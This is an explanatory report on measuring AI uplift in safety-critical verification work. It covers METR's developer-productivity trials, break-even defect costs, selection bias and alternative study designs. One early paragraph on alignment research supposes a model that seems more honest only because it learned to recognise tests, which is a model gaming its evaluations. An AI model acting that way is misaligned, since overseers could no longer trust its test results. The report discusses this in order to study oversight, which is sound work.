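# Measuring whether AI assistance speeds up safety-critical verification work

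## What verification work is and what it means to speed it up

Verification work is the checking that people do before anyone relies on a piece of code, a design, a proof or a claim about safety. For example, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the product, and a laboratory tests an AI model before releasing it to customers. AI systems can now do part of this checking, and many users report that the work goes faster. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure more than how long the task takes, because someone must also check what the AI produced, repair its mistakes and deal later with the errors that nobody caught.

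Engineers sometimes use "verification" more narrowly. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* defines software verification as confirming that a product meets its specified requirements ("you built it right") and distinguishes it from validation, which confirms that the product serves its intended use ("you built the right thing"). In practice, a reviewer who approves a change usually vouches for both, and verification work in the broad sense includes both.

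### Four kinds of checking

Code review is the most routine kind of verification work. A programmer submits a proposed change to shared code, usually as a pull request, and other programmers inspect it before it is merged into the main codebase. Google's *Critique*, an account of the company's review tool, describes the usual loop, in which reviewers comment and the author changes the code or replies until the reviewers mark the change "looks good to me". Google also requires approval from an owner of the affected part of the codebase.

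Security auditors look for weaknesses that an attacker could use, in old code as well as new. An auditor examining a hospital's patient portal might find that changing one digit in the web address brings up another patient's records. Ordinary testing would miss this because the portal works correctly for people who use it as intended.

In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks each step. A proof that a sorting program returns the items it was given in ascending order covers every possible list, whereas tests cover only the lists somebody tried.

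The newest kind is checking results in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Suppose a company trains a model to stop deceiving users and its test scores improve. Someone then has to establish whether the model became more honest or only learned to recognise the tests. One method is to read the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, and calls the ability to validate alignment techniques "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves".

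Whether verification work is safety-critical depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. NASA applies the term to anything that "could cause or lead to severe injury, major damage, or mission failure" if people build it badly or leave it uncorrected. A reviewer may use the same tool for routine work on the colour of a button and for safety-critical work on the dosing code of an insulin pump. NASA's definition also covers software that only detects and corrects a hazardous state.

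The question matters now because AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) puts the share at about 90% for the code of Anthropic's model Claude. These companies also expect AI to accelerate alignment research, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives that hope as one reason for automating research. But people have limited time to read what AI produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

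### Time, volume, quality and value

Uplift is the change in speed or output that access to AI causes, compared with the same work done without it. Reports of uplift often conflate four quantities. Time per task is the number of hours from receiving a job to handing it over. Volume is the number of jobs a person or team finishes in a given period. Quality, for verification work, mostly means how many real errors the checker catches. Value is what the finished work is worth to the people who rely on it.

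Time saved is often a poor guide to extra output. A reviewer who finishes an hour early may start on the next change, catch up on email or go home. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) compared workers' estimates of time saved with their estimates of extra output and found essentially no correlation (0.008). Both estimates are self-reported and therefore noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero, but the result gives no support for converting hours saved into work produced.

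Volume is the easiest of the four to collect because software firms log every change automatically, but it is a poor guide to the other three. *EngThrive* (2026), which sets out a way to measure developers' work, warns that more pull requests do not necessarily mean more value or fewer incidents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar caveat about its own count of lines of code, which it says measures "quantity over quality".

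Quality is harder to observe because it depends on the errors the reviewer missed. An escaped defect is a real error that passes review and remains in the finished work, though some are discovered later. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, that had passed code review. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts an early study that credited formal inspection with finding 82% of the known defects in a released product. Errors that nobody found are not in that total, so they do not lower the percentage.

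Value is the hardest to determine, and it can change differently from speed even when nobody makes a mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example (METR, 2026). An engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer divides the day the same way, the output is now four documents and eight pull requests.

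The engineer's productivity gain depends on how it is measured. The old day's work used to take eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two and depends on how well extra pull requests can substitute for extra documents. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%. With a fivefold speedup on pull requests that used to take five hours each, the uplift is 67% for the old day's work and 200% for the new day's work, and value rises by 124%.

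Gains in speed exceed gains in value because people shift towards tasks that AI has made easier. A security team might run a hundred AI scans a week that it would never have paid a person to do. The uplift is enormous if measured by the hours those scans would have taken by hand, but the team may learn little from them. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

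### What a review costs once the misses are counted

Net productivity is output after counting the time that people spend prompting the AI, checking its answers and repairing its mistakes, and after counting the cost of the errors that slip through. For a single review it is simplest to write this as a cost:

**net cost = hours spent + (expected escaped defects × cost of one escaped defect, in hours)**

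The hours spent include prompting, checking and repairing. Expected escaped defects are the average number of serious errors that remain after a review of this kind; 0.20 means one for every five reviews. The last quantity is the hours of investigation, repair and cleanup that an escaped defect later requires, plus any other damage, converted into hours as well as possible. It usually grows the longer the defect goes unnoticed.

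Take a review that needs 10 hours without AI and misses 0.20 serious defects on average. With AI it takes 7 hours and misses 0.25. On the clock that is a saving of 30%. Let *c* stand for the cost of one escaped defect in hours. The net costs are then:

unaided: 10 + 0.20*c*

aided: 7 + 0.25*c*

The aided review is cheaper as long as

7 + 0.25*c* < 10 + 0.20*c*

0.05*c* < 3

*c* < 60

| Cost of one escaped defect | Unaided review | Aided review | Effect of AI |
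|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 10 + 8 = 18 hours | 7 + 10 = 17 hours | saves 1 hour |
| 60 hours | 10 + 12 = 22 hours | 7 + 15 = 22 hours | none |
| 100 hours | 10 + 20 = 30 hours | 7 + 25 = 32 hours | costs 2 hours |

If a missed defect takes 40 hours to deal with, AI still saves time overall, but only one hour instead of three. At 100 hours, the AI-assisted review takes more time overall than it saves. The break-even point is 60 hours, or a week and a half of one person's work, and a serious defect in a medical device or a payment system can easily take more than that.

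The break-even point is the hours saved divided by the extra defects that escape, here 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60 hours per escaped defect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this the break-even defect cost. The idea comes from health economics, where a similar ratio compares a treatment's cost with the health gained. Whoever runs the study doesn't need to know what a defect costs, because each organization can compare the 60 hours with its own estimate. A bank and a games studio can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same result.

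Lijo applied the calculation to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because the AI model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 0.245 more wrong answers, so AI saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

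A tool can also be useful without saving any time. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) examined static analysis tools, which scan code for likely errors without running it. In one organisation, the modelling showed almost no difference in total effort with or without the scanner, but an estimated 11% fewer defects escaped. A study that measured only time would have found almost no benefit.

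The formula also helps clarify the disagreement over human code review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) contends that such review is no longer worth the time, because developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it while AI agents leave fewer and fewer defects to find. If each escaped defect causes a loss equivalent to 100 hours, dropping a 10-hour human review saves time overall only if the reviewer would have caught fewer than 0.1 additional defects per review. At 1,000 hours per defect, the limit is 0.01. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on the loss from each escaped defect as well as on AI error rates, so it may well hold for an internal dashboard and fail for a flight controller.

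The two parts of the formula depend on each other, because a reviewer can always cut the hours by checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft the same brief, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only skims it and finishes in 6 minutes. Measuring time alone would strongly favor the second analyst, who left both errors in place.

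Misplaced trust has the same effect, and Lijo uses a simple model of checking to calculate the loss. Suppose finding an error takes κ minutes of checking on average, and the worker believes the AI to be *m* times more reliable than it is. If the true error rate is high enough that even this worker does some checking, the loss per task, counting the extra defects, is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes. With κ at five minutes and *m* at ten, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes but actually loses 33.5. Lijo also tested this with AI reviewers, who checked financial briefs of which 30% contained a wrong figure. Reviewers given the true rate let none through, while those told the rate was 3% checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it is unclear whether people would respond as sharply, but one would expect the effect to go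 in the same direction.

### How to tell whether AI made the difference

Every number in the example above is a comparison with how the same review would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly. A reviewer cannot do the same review both ways, because the second time they already know the code. Researchers therefore compare a group that uses AI with one that does not.

In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides which people or which tasks get AI. Any other differences between the groups, such as in task difficulty or reviewer experience, are due to chance, and a large enough trial makes them small. To measure quality as well as speed, the researchers also need an auditor to check the finished work from both groups for remaining defects, without knowing which reviews had AI help. The trial measures AI's average effect. It cannot show which particular tasks AI sped up,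 because each task is done only once, either with AI or without it.

A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, allowing for chance. If researchers ran the same trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. These intervals matter for verification work because serious misses are rare. A trial of the review in the example might have 830 reviews in each group, each missing at most one serious defect, and find miss rates of 0.20 and 0.25. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.01 to 0.09. Dividing the three hours saved by each end puts the break-even point anywhere between 33 and 300 hours per missed defect. The time saving is much easier to detect. If review times typically vary by about five hours around their average, 45 reviews in each group would usually be enough.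 So a study large enough to show that AI saves time can be far too small to show whether the saving is worthwhile.

Observational comparisons use records of work that people did anyway, without assigning AI at random. They cost little and can include thousands of workers. Their weakness is the selection effect, which distorts the comparison when the people or tasks in one group differ systematically from those in the other. Suppose AI has no effect on review time, and a firm reviews 100 routine changes at 4 hours each and 100 difficult ones at 16 hours each. If reviewers use AI on 80 of the routine changes and 20 of the difficult ones, the aided reviews average 6.4 hours and the unaided ones 13.6, so AI would appear to cut review time by more than half.

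Comparing the same team before and after it adopts AI avoids some of this problem but introduces another, because other things change over the same months. OpenAI acknowledges this about the rise in its number of experiments per researcher, since the supply of computing power grew over the same period as the use of its coding agents.

The easiest way to gather evidence is to ask people how much faster they work. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked practitioners how long a one-day task would take them with AI, and about 95% of the answers implied a time saving. The study warns that such answers may reflect optimism or a wish to give an acceptable reply. People can also be satisfied with a tool even when they think it saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant,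 while around 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour.

Reviewers who judge whether AI sped up their work are comparing the time a review took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. That guess can be badly off. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, developers overestimated the help they got from AI by 40 percentage points on average. People might learn to guess their hours better with practice and a good log of past reviews. But practice won't help them sense how many defects they have just missed, because a review that overlooked a serious error feels the same at the end as one that had nothing to find.

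## The 2025 randomized trial that found experienced developers slower with AI

In METR's 2025 randomized trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI available and some without (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Although they had logged their hours, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by a fifth.

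The result surprised the researchers because earlier experiments had mostly found gains. A year before, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers that AI cut time on a complex assigned task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval.

### How the trial worked

METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, or saved changes, to it. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

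Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any likely to take more than about two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one task into several pull requests.

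On the 136 tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they expected it not to help. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search a project, edit files and run commands, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR supplied subscriptions and basic training. On the other 110 tasks, developers could use a search engine but not generative AI.

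The developers timed themselves, reporting the active time they spent before submitting a pull request and the time they spent revising it after another developer had reviewed it. Time spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. They also recorded their screens for most tasks, which let the researchers check the self-reports. On the tasks with usable recordings, the estimated slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own figures.

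### From task times to a 19% slowdown

Some tasks took minutes and others took many hours, so a few long ones can dominate a simple average. Becker and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithm of each task's completion time. On a logarithmic scale, a task that stretches from one hour to 1.2 hours counts the same as one that stretches from five hours to six. They fitted this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

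AI equals 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The developer's forecast is a proxy for the task's difficulty, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. β is the difference in log time between tasks with and without AI that looked equally hard beforehand. A difference in log time corresponds to a ratio of times, so the percentage change is e^β − 1. The published result, a 19% increase in time, corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

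Adjusting for task difficulty considerably reduced the estimated slowdown. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks randomly assigned to that group happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the tasks in the other group.

METR (2026) reports a 95% interval of +2% to +39%. The interval is slightly lopsided around 19% because it was converted from a log scale, where it runs from about 0.02 to 0.33. It narrowly excludes a speedup, but the size of the slowdown remains very uncertain, since 5% and 35% are both compatible with the data.

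The estimate is an average across developers, three quarters of whom were slower with AI and a quarter faster. It also measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. Developers never prompted a model in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it was not allowed. Both make the two groups of tasks more alike, so the slowdown from actual use may have been somewhat larger.

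### What the developers believed

METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. Both groups overestimated the benefit of AI by more than the developers did.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
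| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The developers expected it to take 76 minutes with AI. After weeks of experience, they thought it took 80, but the measured effect implies it took 119.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they had some sense of where it would help most. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. A team could therefore reasonably ask its engineers which jobs suit AI, while giving little weight to their estimates of the hours it saves.

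A weakness of the estimate after the trial is that it came from an exit survey asking for one overall figure, so each developer had to sum up weeks of mixed work from memory. But the forecasts developers made for each task were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

METR (2025) regards the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured result as firmer evidence than the slowdown itself. Even the end of the measured interval most favourable to AI, which is close to zero, is more than 20 percentage points from what the developers believed. METR also expects the gap to hold in more settings than the 19% slowdown. It considered the headline "Developers Overestimate Speedup" but decided that this would understate the slowdown it had measured.

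### Where the time went

To find out how the developers spent their time, METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of roughly ten seconds. The researchers removed faulty recordings and those that did not match the reported times, which left 74 tasks to compare. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reading its output. They were also idle somewhat more, and one developer said they used Twitter while waiting.

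Developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it. If those shares hold for a task that takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100, review and cleanup take about 11 minutes and waiting takes about 5. Together, that is less than the 19 extra minutes, even before subtracting any time AI saved on typing and searching, so prompting, idling and other activities must account for the rest. The shares are approximate because the labellers started with the shorter recordings.

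Developers using METR's Cursor subscriptions accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. After rejecting a suggestion, a developer might try another prompt or give up and write the code by hand, and one developer lost at least an hour this way on a single task. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

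Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so these findings are suggestive at best.

Two of the five likely causes concern the developers themselves. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them more on kinds of task they had done before. AI could help with unfamiliar work. One developer, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without it. The developers were also too optimistic about AI. They were free to work without it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Overconfidence may therefore have contributed to the slowdown as well as kept them from noticing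 it.

The remaining three causes are that the models were unreliable, did worse in large and complex projects, and lacked information that the maintainers had never written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The developer knew the data that made the line necessary, but the model had no access to that data.

In a follow-up experiment, AI-written code that ran correctly still needed work before it could be merged. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked alone. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers inspected 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed the maintainers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had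 gaps in their documentation.

METR's staff estimated that the four would need an average of 26 minutes of repair each, about a third of the time the original maintainers had typically needed to do such a task from scratch. But the staff could compare them with the finished human solution, which a developer doing the task for the first time could not do, and METR calls its estimates very rough.

### The debate over the result

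The trial had only sixteen developers. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, argued that its design could not support a precise estimate of speedup. Recht would have preferred METR to publish the raw data and each group's mean and standard deviation instead of pages of statistical checks. METR has since released the dataset. A simple comparison of means shows a 34% slowdown, which is larger than the slowdown from the regression, so Recht's objection affects the precision of the result more than its direction.

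The precision depends on what one wants to generalize to. METR's main interval treats the tasks as the source of chance variation. Its lower end is only +2%, so a slight widening would make it include zero. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues also accounted for chance in which developers took part, by repeatedly resampling developers and then their tasks. Data from these 16 developers alone cannot show how much the result of a similar trial elsewhere would differ. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses collections of other randomized trials to estimate how much results usually vary between studies.

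Other objections concern the experiment's procedure. METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them no financial reason to hurry, but the rate was the same with and without AI. It decided against bonuses for finished tasks because they might have encouraged developers to split up their work or lower their standards. Developers might also have done more within each task when they used AI, but those who said they did had a smaller slowdown than those who said they did not. About an eighth of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so the researchers had to estimate the time for later revisions. When they assumed an hour of revisions for each unreviewed task done without AI and none for those done with it, the slowdown was still 14%.

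Inexperience with the tools is harder to rule out. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor and suggested that the slowdown mainly reflected a steep learning curve. The one developer listed with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI.

Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools, so a learning curve could not explain why this trial came out differently. Over 90% of the developers had used language models before, and the expert forecasters knew how much experience they had. Rush also noted that people who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, so a test of veteran users could make AI look more useful only because their unassisted work had declined. Rush conceded that some skills might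 take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial could not measure their effect.

The trial's data give the learning-curve theory little support. Excluding up to eight of each developer's first AI-allowed tasks barely changes the result. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had in fact used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, and this developer was slower with AI. Adding them to the group with the most Cursor experience reduces its apparent 25% speedup to roughly zero, though two people are far too few to settle whether the theory is right.

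According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, advised developers to start new chats often, choose models for their strengths and set firm limits on the time they spend with them. Anthony used Gemini to understand code and Claude to restructure and debug it. A time limit would guard against the lost hours that other participants described, but keeping to one takes discipline because the next prompt might always work. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

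METR accepts the objection that the developers knew their code unusually well. It counts familiarity among the likely causes of the slowdown and says the result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Familiarity may also help explain why the result differs from that of the Google trial, in which Paradis and colleagues gave engineers a task set by the researchers instead of one from the engineers' own backlog. The two trials also used different tools, so familiarity may not fully explain the difference.

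The age of the models is the most serious limit on using the figure today. The developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, typically directing one AI assistant at a time. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in a specific setting. By February 2026, after a second trial that had recruitment problems, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. The 19% slowdown is now a historical measurement and should not be used to estimate the effect of current tools.

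### What carries over to verification

The developers in the trial were writing changes for other people to check. They did some verification, since they tested their own work and read the AI's code closely, and their projects had high standards for accepting code. But nobody asked them to audit a system or look for planted errors, and Becker and colleagues note that the tasks did not include reviewing other people's pull requests. METR also did not measure the time reviewers spent, so the results don't show whether code written with AI took longer to review. The developers spent an average of 15 minutes revising their work after review when they had used AI and 9 minutes when they had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

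The trial measured maintenance work, so it doesn't establish whether AI would speed up or slow down auditing. Auditors often work on code they have never seen, and the developers in the trial found AI most useful on unfamiliar code. But those developers knew their projects well enough to recognize bad suggestions. An outside auditor may lack that knowledge and might finish sooner by accepting a plausible wrong answer.

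The gap between perceived and actual speed is more likely to carry over to verification work, and so is the trial's method. Researchers can list the audits in advance, collect forecasts of how long each will take, and randomly choose which ones get AI. They would also have to count the defects that each audit misses, which METR did not need to do because its question was about speed.

That count could easily change the conclusion. On a task that takes two hours without AI, a 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes. If an escaped defect takes 40 hours to deal with, AI would make up for the slowdown by preventing one escaped defect in every 105 tasks. If it let one more through in every 105 tasks, the total time lost would be double the measured slowdown. A trial of 246 tasks is far too small to tell those two cases apart.

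## Why randomized trials became harder to run, and what is used instead

In August 2025 METR began a second randomized trial to test whether newer AI tools sped developers up. As in the first trial, developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly selected which ones they could do with AI. But by then many developers relied on AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole programming task from a short instruction, and some no longer wanted to work without them. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the resulting data unreliable and announced that METR would change its method.

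The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR reports the change in the time a task took, so a negative number means developers were faster with AI.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
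| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the new estimates imply 82 minutes for a returning developer and 96 for a new one. The intervals for both savings include zero, so chance could explain either one. The comparison with the first trial is also less reliable because only ten of the original sixteen developers returned, and they chose whether to do so. One developer whom METR invited back was torn, wanting to help but adding, "I really like using AI!"

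### Missing developers and missing tasks

Developers who expect the most from AI have the most to lose in a trial that may randomly bar them from using it. A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said in a METR survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

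Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts 5% from seven of them and 60% from the other three. The true average saving is:

(7 × 5 + 3 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 215 ÷ 1,000 = 21.5%

Now suppose developers like this one withhold half of their high-gain tasks. On average each submits seven ordinary tasks and 1.5 high-gain ones, and the trial measures:

(7 × 5 + 1.5 × 60) ÷ 850 = 125 ÷ 850 = 14.7%

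Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submit, but their choice of which tasks to submit biases the result. Recruiting more developers who choose the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. If developers withheld every task on which AI saves a lot of time, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

The size of the error also depends on how much AI would have helped with the missing tasks. One developer admitted to avoiding issues that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two, a saving of 90%. If the three high-gain tasks in the example were like these, the true saving would be 30.5% and the measured one 20%.

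The same calculation applies to developers who don't take part at all. METR thinks both kinds of selection affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI.

METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. Based on its interviews and surveys, it believes that rising expectations of AI were the main reason people opted out and that lower pay contributed. Because both expectations and pay changed between the trials, METR cannot tell from the data how much each mattered. It could have separated their effects by randomly offering developers different rates.

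### Unfinished tasks and overlapping hours

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandon the hardest AI-free tasks, the ones they finish will tend to be quicker, and AI will appear to save less time than it does. Adjusting for the developer's forecast helps only if the developer anticipated the difficulty.

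Agents also made hours hard to count, because developers would often start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finished. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, lets it run for an hour, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The task takes 25 minutes of the developer's own time, which is 58% less, but 85 minutes from start to finish, which is 42% more. Both figures are correct, but if some developers in a trial report their own time and others report the total, the average will mean very little.

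Several developers told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Some also said they now attempted different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them. METR considered all these problems less severe than the developers and tasks missing from the trial. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the trial measured, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the speedup's size.

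In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used the released data to explore how much larger the speedup from AI might be. TFD estimated that AI cut task time by 6% across all developers, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. For the developer who appeared to gain most, the estimate was 25%.

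TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing. It assumed that the missing tasks had the same extra gain as the high-forecast tasks, and that the missing developers gained about as much as the developer with the largest gain. This raised the estimated speedup from 6% to 20%.

The 20% figure is neither a best estimate nor an upper limit. TFD deliberately used values that favored a large speedup, including the one-hour threshold, and did not calculate the uncertainty. The highest of 57 noisy estimates is also usually high partly by luck. But the true speedup could still be larger, because the calculation can only extrapolate from tasks that developers were willing to submit, and few of those can have resembled the 20-hour job that AI does in two hours.

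### Other ways to measure uplift

METR listed several alternatives to randomizing tasks that developers choose themselves. Each avoids some of the difficulties, usually by giving up something the original design could measure.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone does the same fixed task | The effect of AI on a task that nobody can withhold | Whether the gain carries over to the jobs people normally do |
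| Chance assigns people, not tasks, to AI | Changes in a person's whole output, including projects they would not otherwise have started | Small effects, unless the trial is large |
| Short trial with high pay | A comparison without AI that even keen AI users may accept | Effects that take months to appear |
| Usage logs | What people use AI for in their real work | How long that work would have taken without AI |
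| Questionnaires | How valuable people think their extra work is | Whether they are right |

Economists can also compare companies that adopted AI at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) does this for 718 firms.

METR has since tried a fixed task in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

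This design avoids the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. It also means that the 1.8 is a gain over an older model and doesn't directly measure the gain over working without AI. Measuring that would still require comparing one of the models with no AI on the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift* is a pilot with a single task, which had an unusually clear score because anyone can time a script.

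*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes four kinds of experiment with teams of a person and an AI. One aim is to estimate how much the person's labor still adds as models improve, which comparing two models cannot measure.

A trial with fixed tasks can still give an imprecise answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures with either a language model or only the internet. On a typical task, the estimated success rate was 1.4 times as high with the language model. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from AI reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

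Randomizing people instead of tasks also makes the estimate less precise, because differences in skill no longer largely cancel out as they do when each developer works both with and without AI. If METR had split its 57 developers into groups of 28 and 29, and the standard deviation of developers' average task times were 40% of the mean, the 95% interval would extend about 21 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The study could then easily fail to detect a true saving of 20%. Some people would also still refuse to work without AI, perhaps more often, because they would have to give it up for every task.

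Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that reduced this last problem by recruiting researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Of these, 400 chosen at random got free use of Claude Code for two months. Six months into the trial, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so this doesn't rule out a later gain. But counting only new projects would have made AI's effect on finished research look much more favorable.

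Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents, and they produced more research than those who had not. Without the randomized group, Anthropic could not have told whether the agents caused the difference, because productive researchers may have been quicker to try them.

Some people in the control group also used AI. For example, 28% of the group used it for robustness checks, which test whether a finding holds under different assumptions, compared with 39% of those given Claude Code. Robustness checks are a kind of verification work, so this difference is encouraging, but it measures how many people used AI for checking, not how many errors they found. Because some of the control group used AI, the trial measures the effect of offering people one more AI tool, which is probably smaller than the effect of AI itself.

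A short trial with high pay would keep the AI-free comparison and make it easier for participants to accept. If 800 tasks took two hours each, raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour would increase the wage bill from $80,000 to $240,000. But money may not be the main obstacle. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, published by the AI policy research institute GovAI, says the scarcest resource is skilled people, especially to handle operations. GovAI also notes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit companies' model release schedules, and would ideally like a new round of trials every six months.

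### Logs and questionnaires

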